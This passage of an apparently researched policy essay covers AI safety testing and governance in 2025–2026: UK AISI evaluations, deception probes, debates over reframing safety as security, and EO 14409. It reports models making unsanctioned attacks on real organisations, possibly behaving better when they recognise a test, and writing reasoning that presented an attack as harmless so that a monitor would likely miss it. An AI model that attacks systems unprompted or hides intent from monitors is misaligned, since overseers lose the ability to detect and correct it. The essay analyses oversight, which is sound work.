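| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
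| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because something got in its way, so it might do worse in an easier setting. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

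Measured misbehaviour fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. However, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or better at recognising when they were being tested.

The incident also exposed weaknesses at the institute. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in this and similar incidents elsewhere was a lack of monitoring (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start. AISI has since tightened its security and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

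Kyle's promise that UK AISI's work would not change has held up well on loss of control, and the evidence goes beyond one investigation after an embarrassing accident. In November 2025 the institute reported on tests of three Anthropic models for signs of misalignment, though it described such tests as "still nascent". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setting that the models could not reliably tell from real use. By February 2026 a fund for alignment research that the institute runs with partners had reached £27 million and supported 60 projects. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute also tested the model for unsanctioned attacks before OpenAI released it.

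### Have institutions retreated from verification?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe a "verification retreat" in their May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They cite the renaming of the British and American institutes and the change in the summits' theme from safety to action to impact. They also argue that Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more limited and practical interpretability research, although they name Anthropic as a counterexample.

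Their larger argument is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because the model uses it, but cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. They examined 21 laws, codes and other governance documents and concluded that many rely on evidence that outside evaluators cannot currently get. They checked only four of the documents against the primary legal text, so the details of the inventory may be unreliable.

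The argument about institutions is weak for Britain. Names and summit themes show what politicians want to emphasise, but AISI's research on misalignment grew after the renaming. Seth and Sankarapu accept that outside testing expanded and that each of the changes they list had its own cause. "Retreat" also suggests that governments gave up a capability they once had, but no institute could verify the absence of hidden objectives in 2023 either. The term fits Washington better, given CAISI's focus on "demonstrable" risks and the narrow tests under EO 14409.

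The part about evidence is much stronger, and AISI's own results support it. If researchers who can read the model's full written reasoning cannot tell whether Mythos 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5 or only more alert to tests, more tests of the same kind may not show which is true. Reading the reasoning can also fail to reveal a problem. Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning presented the attack as harmless.

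Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity associated with behavior such as deception. They cite research in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, a flag would not prove that a response was deceptive. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 97 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

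They would therefore require two further kinds of evidence, one from switching off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes and the other from comparing the model before and after safety training. They concede that a developer might learn to satisfy all three checks without making its model safer. Testing a model's internals without exposing its weights is currently practical only for models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest ones. To test the largest models, an institute would need much deeper access than AISI had in the Mythos 5 investigation, and developers can refuse it under the present voluntary agreements.

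## Whether reframing preserves a proposal

Since 2025, people who want governments to test or regulate frontier models have had to decide how to present the idea. A testing programme can look for models that deceive their operators, and it can also help defend power plants against hackers. It makes sense to present testing as a way to protect power plants if that is all officials care about, but a programme adopted for that reason might not look for deception.

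### The argument for reframing

The case for presenting safety proposals as security or growth measures has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments adopt measures that serve their declared aims.
2. Some safety measures also serve national security or economic growth.
3. These measures still protect people from AI when a government adopts them under another name.
4. Advocates should therefore present them as security or growth measures.

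Right after Trump won the 2024 election, some safety advocates recommended projects that a Republican administration would want anyway, such as monitoring the chip supply chain. This would reduce chip smuggling to China and help the government learn who had large amounts of computing power. The advocates expected little from treaties solely about AI safety. They also thought the Defense Department might become an ally once AI posed a credible threat to national security.

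Much of this has held up. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, now leads testing under EO 14409. But the same advocates expected Trump to tighten chip controls on China, and in January 2026 his officials relaxed them for the H200. A government's stated aims are therefore only a rough guide to what it will do, especially when two of them conflict.

Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, made a more careful version of the argument in November 2025. Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described three paths for advocates:

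- They can try to increase political interest in AI safety, by persuading officials directly or by persuading the public.
- They can take the level of interest as given, and develop proposals that reduce AI risks and "genuinely serve other political or policy goals".
- They can prepare detailed proposals for the moment when interest returns, perhaps after an AI failure or a striking new capability.

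She would like different organisations to pursue all three at once. Only the second is reframing, and she supports it only where the overlap is genuine. In her view, advocates should not "shoehorn in" safety policies by pretending that they serve another goal. She presents this as a matter of integrity, but it is also practical, because an official who discovers the pretence will probably not trust the next proposal.

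Whittlestone gives three examples of genuine overlap. One is defensive technology, such as vaccines developed with AI that would also protect people against pathogens designed with AI. Another is AISI and similar institutes, which warn governments of dangers but also help them spot useful applications and understand foreign threats. The last is crisis preparedness, because any government would want to be ready for a wave of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, whatever it thinks of more extreme risks.

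The last two examples fared well over the following year. AISI continued its work, and CAISI signed agreements with three more developers. Trump's order, as published by the White House, directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. The advice to prepare proposals in advance also looks sound, because pre-release testing was ready to use when Mythos alarmed officials in spring 2026. Leicht had been sceptical of this kind of preparation in the March 2025 essay *Against Wake-Up Calls*, warning that some people thought they were ready for AI's large effects to reshape policy, but nobody was. He was partly right, because in June 2026 officials had no agreed procedure for deciding whether to restrict a model already on the market.

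Governments can adopt all of Whittlestone's examples, such as funding vaccines, studying models and rehearsing for emergencies, without placing a duty on developers. That is probably why these measures fit so easily with security and growth. A reporting duty or a power to block a release is harder to reframe as a growth measure, because the companies it covers will say it slows them down.

Her condition also poses a problem for the premise that measures keep their effect. Suppose a safety institute tests models for hacking, biological weapons and deception of their operators. A cyber agency has a genuine interest in the hacking tests but perhaps not in the others, so an honest advocate would offer it only the hacking tests. The more strictly advocates follow her condition, the less of the original measure the agency may adopt.

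### Would officials see through a new label?

In his essay after the Paris summit, Leicht warned advocates against "reframing without reconsidering". In his example, a head of AI safety called Saulus returns to Congress as Paulus, the head of AI security, with the same concerns about open models and loss of control. Members of Congress will soon ask what the difference is, and Paulus needs a better answer than that Republicans like the word "security". Leicht granted that a new name might eventually become established, but thought advocates could not wait for that.

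He argues that support from both parties "has to be bought" with substantive changes. Advocates had already added secure data centres and tough export controls to their demands, but AI safety was still seen as a Biden policy. He wanted them to decide which of their 2023 demands to give up. A new name could then be a useful signal of a real change.

Whittlestone's condition answers part of this objection. Someone who proposes hacking tests because they protect hospitals isn't disguising anything. But Leicht could reply that officials judge advocates as well as proposals, and will distrust even a genuine overlap when the person pointing it out is someone they associate with the other party.

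Later events mostly support him. Britain's institute changed its agenda along with its name, as Peter Kyle dropped its work on bias and added a team on criminal misuse. In Washington, Trump cut the access window in his 2026 order from 90 days to 30 after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks also got agreement that the order would cover only advanced models.

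A security justification was therefore not enough to preserve the proposal intact, even after Mythos. To get a presidential order, supporters of testing had to accept that it would be voluntary and that the time for it would be cut by two thirds, to 30 days. That was a moderate concession, although it leaves testers little time to investigate a surprising result.

By July 2026 Leicht had become more hopeful about security arguments, as long as the right people made them. He doubted that opponents could portray hawkish officials such as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as AI safety activists. He wanted a range of organisations that could explain the case for safety to different political camps in each camp's own terms. This is compatible with his earlier essay, because a security official who wants models tested does not need to reframe anything. But it suggests that advocates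 may achieve more by finding people who already hold security views than by adopting those views themselves.

Advocates can also take a proposal to another government instead of changing its justification. California passed SB 53 in September 2025 as a law about catastrophic risk, while the federal government was avoiding the word "safety". In his essay after Paris, Leicht had advised against fights over state laws because he thought they would achieve little and give opponents more ammunition. Trump did order a legal campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, but SB 53 placed binding duties on American frontier developers, and some of its text later appeared in a bipartisan draft in Congress. Reframing is the best choice only if no other government with real authority will adopt the proposal as it is.

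### What the word "safety" means to an engineer

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and groups focused on "AI safety" of "safety revisionism". They use the term to mean replacing established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones that make it easier to put AI into military use.

Their starting point is the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate in exchange for a technology's benefits, which sets a threshold above which somebody has to act. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks people already accept. In a democracy, he thought, engineers should estimate the risk and leave the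 public and its representatives to decide how much is acceptable.

Engineers then check whether a system stays within its limit. One common scale, the safety integrity level, describes how often a protective system fails when needed. At the lowest level it fails in 1% to 10% of cases, and at the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies use the term for much looser arguments about broad claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining or quantifying the phrase. Tests of general ability have a similar problem. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they would not approve a "generic" vehicle because it did well on a set of puzzles.

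A defence official who hears that a model has a safety case and has passed red-teaming may think it has met the standards that apply to reactors or aircraft. The military could then deploy an unreliable system, putting civilians and soldiers at risk. The two researchers also expect low standards to spread to civilian industries, which often borrow military standards.

The paper mainly criticises companies and safety groups, though it also criticises AISI and a Pentagon task force for relying on tests of general ability. It doesn't attack the renaming of the testing institutes, but it is relevant to reframing because a security agency that sponsors AI testing is usually a potential customer too. The NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos on military networks when Trump gave it the power to set the threshold for covered models. An advocate who persuades such an agency that frontier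 models matter for national security may speed up their use in settings where nobody has shown that they are reliable.

One objection is that governments had no risk threshold for frontier AI that anyone could weaken. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that societies have yet to agree on one. They can answer that they want to protect the thresholds that already exist for the weapons, power stations and networks into which people now put AI.

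Another reply is that broad tests look more useful now than when they wrote. They think worries about AI systems acting on their own are speculative and have distracted people from proper engineering. In summer 2026, models that OpenAI and AISI were testing attacked real organisations without being told to. Engineers who tested those models only for their intended use might never have looked for that behaviour. The incidents do not weaken the demand for separate evidence before a model goes into a weapon or a power station. A government needs both kinds of test, because a good result on one cannot replace the other.

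Khlaaf and West's criticism of who sets thresholds applies quite directly to EO 14409. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they complain that AI companies have taken over the decision. Trump's order gives the decision to a government agency instead, but the public cannot see the result and Congress did not vote on it.

### Racing and secrecy

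Security arguments can also encourage governments to race. If advocates convince officials that a model can break into almost any network, the officials may decide to restrict it or to get it before China does, and nothing in the security framing favours restriction. Trump's order reflects both impulses. In it he promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", and three days after signing it he told the national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff.

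In March 2025 Leicht published *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, which disputes the common view that AI's move into national security is inevitable. If he is right, advocates who adopt security language because they think the shift is inevitable help to bring it about. In his earlier essay after Paris, he had pointed out that many safety advocates were worried about racing and the growing role of security agencies, and could hardly keep those worries at the centre of their platform while presenting themselves as security hawks.

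The best reply is that the race would have happened without these advocates. Biden's chip controls, DeepSeek's success and the 2024 proposal for an AI Manhattan Project all came before advocates turned to security language in large numbers. If they had stayed out of the security debate, officials would have heard mostly from people who wanted to go faster. Security can also be a reason for caution, as when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market. Which effect is larger is hard to judge, because nobody can observe how American officials would have talked about AI without these advocates.

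The objection about secrecy is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. The renamed British institute published a long investigation of Mythos 5 that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. CAISI published some of its work in its first year under a security mandate. Biden's Commerce Department, in a rule that also served safety aims, planned to keep all developers' reports confidential. Secrecy seems to depend more on which agency does the work than on whether a government calls the work security. However, a security justification makes it much easier to give the work to a spy agency.

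Other measures could reduce some of the harm from a classified threshold. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, whether a public compute threshold or a classified assessment, should only select which models need closer attention. It wants the government to combine the trigger with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for changes made after the original training, incident reports and the authority to update the criteria. Incident reports would be especially useful because they could reveal that a model below a secret threshold was dangerous.

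### Four tests of survival

The debate about reframing often gets stuck because people mean different things when they say that a proposal "survived". A government can keep an institute's staff and budget while changing what it looks for. Four questions make the comparison more precise:

- **Same risks:** does the measure still cover the harms that the original covered?
- **Same duty:** must developers do as much as before, and what happens if they refuse?
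- **Same independence:** is the assessor as free as before from an interest in the result, whether commercial or governmental?
- **Same publicity:** can outsiders learn as much about the rules and the findings?

A measure can fail one of these tests and still be worth having, and it can also be stronger than the original. The tests don't show whether a programme works, since a programme could pass all four and never find a dangerous model. They also compare a measure with its predecessor, which may not be the alternative a government was considering.

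Early government access means that a developer lets officials examine a new model before other people can use it. It is a good example because this basic activity hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

| Test | Agreements of 2024 | EO 14409, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risks | Several, including biology and hacking | Hacking only | Narrower |
| Same duty | None | None on paper | Same in law, with more pressure in practice |
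| Same independence | A standards agency that did not need the models for operations | The NSA, which uses such models | Weaker |
| Same publicity | No duty to publish, but some detailed reports | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | Much weaker |

The federal government still tests for most of the dangerous abilities that US AISI examined, because CAISI's separate work with developers extends to biological and chemical weapons. Judging by the order alone would therefore overstate how much coverage of risks was lost. But the new threshold and the president's authority apply only to hacking.

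The result on duty differs between the text of Trump's order and officials' actions. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Ten days after the order, Commerce used export law to force Anthropic's models offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. According to the Center for American Progress, Biden's order, which Trump had attacked as a burden on innovation, regulated AI and cloud companies in only two main ways, both small compared with Trump's programme.

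The pressure on developers therefore grew, but this does not seem to be a stronger version of the original measure, because a duty tells a company in advance what it has to do, and the companies had no such rule in June. The James Madison Institute points out that there was also a milder option. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had suggested that developers give models with substantially new abilities to CAISI a few weeks before release, which would have needed no new law.

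Independence is harder to judge, because an assessor can be too close to the companies or to the government's own operations. The NSA needs no money from developers and has the expertise to disagree with them, but it also employs hackers who could use the models it tests. US AISI had no hackers, but it wasn't fully independent either, because its parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American industry.

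The clearest failure is on publicity. US AISI published detailed reports, including one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it had not promised any. The White House was still keeping its framework secret in October, when Conner asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In a deliberately alarming example from the Center for American Progress, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" shortly before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody. There is no evidence that it has done anything like this, but outsiders could not easily find out, because it has published neither its rules nor a list of partners.

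### Which premises survive

The comparison supports the premise that some safety measures also serve security. Officials wanted to see models early because they were concerned about hacking, not to please safety advocates. The comparison also gives some support to the premise that governments adopt what serves their declared aims, although Trump acted only after Mythos and after Sacks had obtained concessions.

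What happened to the 2024 arrangement weakens the premise that a measure keeps its protective effect when it is reframed. Officials kept the access to models and the hacking tests, which were useful to them, but the public reporting largely disappeared. That was a small loss for someone who wanted testing mainly to prevent attacks on hospitals, but anyone who wanted the public to know whether new models deceive their operators lost most of what the arrangement might have become.

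Reframing has done less damage in Britain, where AISI passes the tests much better because it still studies loss of control and publishes much of what it finds. A security name therefore does not always weaken a measure. The 2024 programme may also be the wrong comparison. Under an administration that had rejected "AI safety", the realistic alternative to security testing might have been no testing, and even a secret hacking benchmark is better than that. This defence is fair for early access, but it would justify almost any reduced measure, so advocates who rely on it should be able to say when a measure would no longer be worth supporting.

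The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, shows a different compromise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks systems in unintended ways;
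2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more risks than EO 14409 does, including biological and chemical threats as well as alignment. It also brings back outside auditors, which had been part of SB 1047 and the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, and Trump signed it. But it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

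In June, the administration accepted a government role in testing for hacking, and in September it accepted a much wider list of risks with the companies in charge. It has not yet combined the government role with the wider list. Advocates who want to use the security framing would do better to negotiate over which risks are covered, who assesses them and whether the results are published than over the name, because the 2026 order weakened those terms most.
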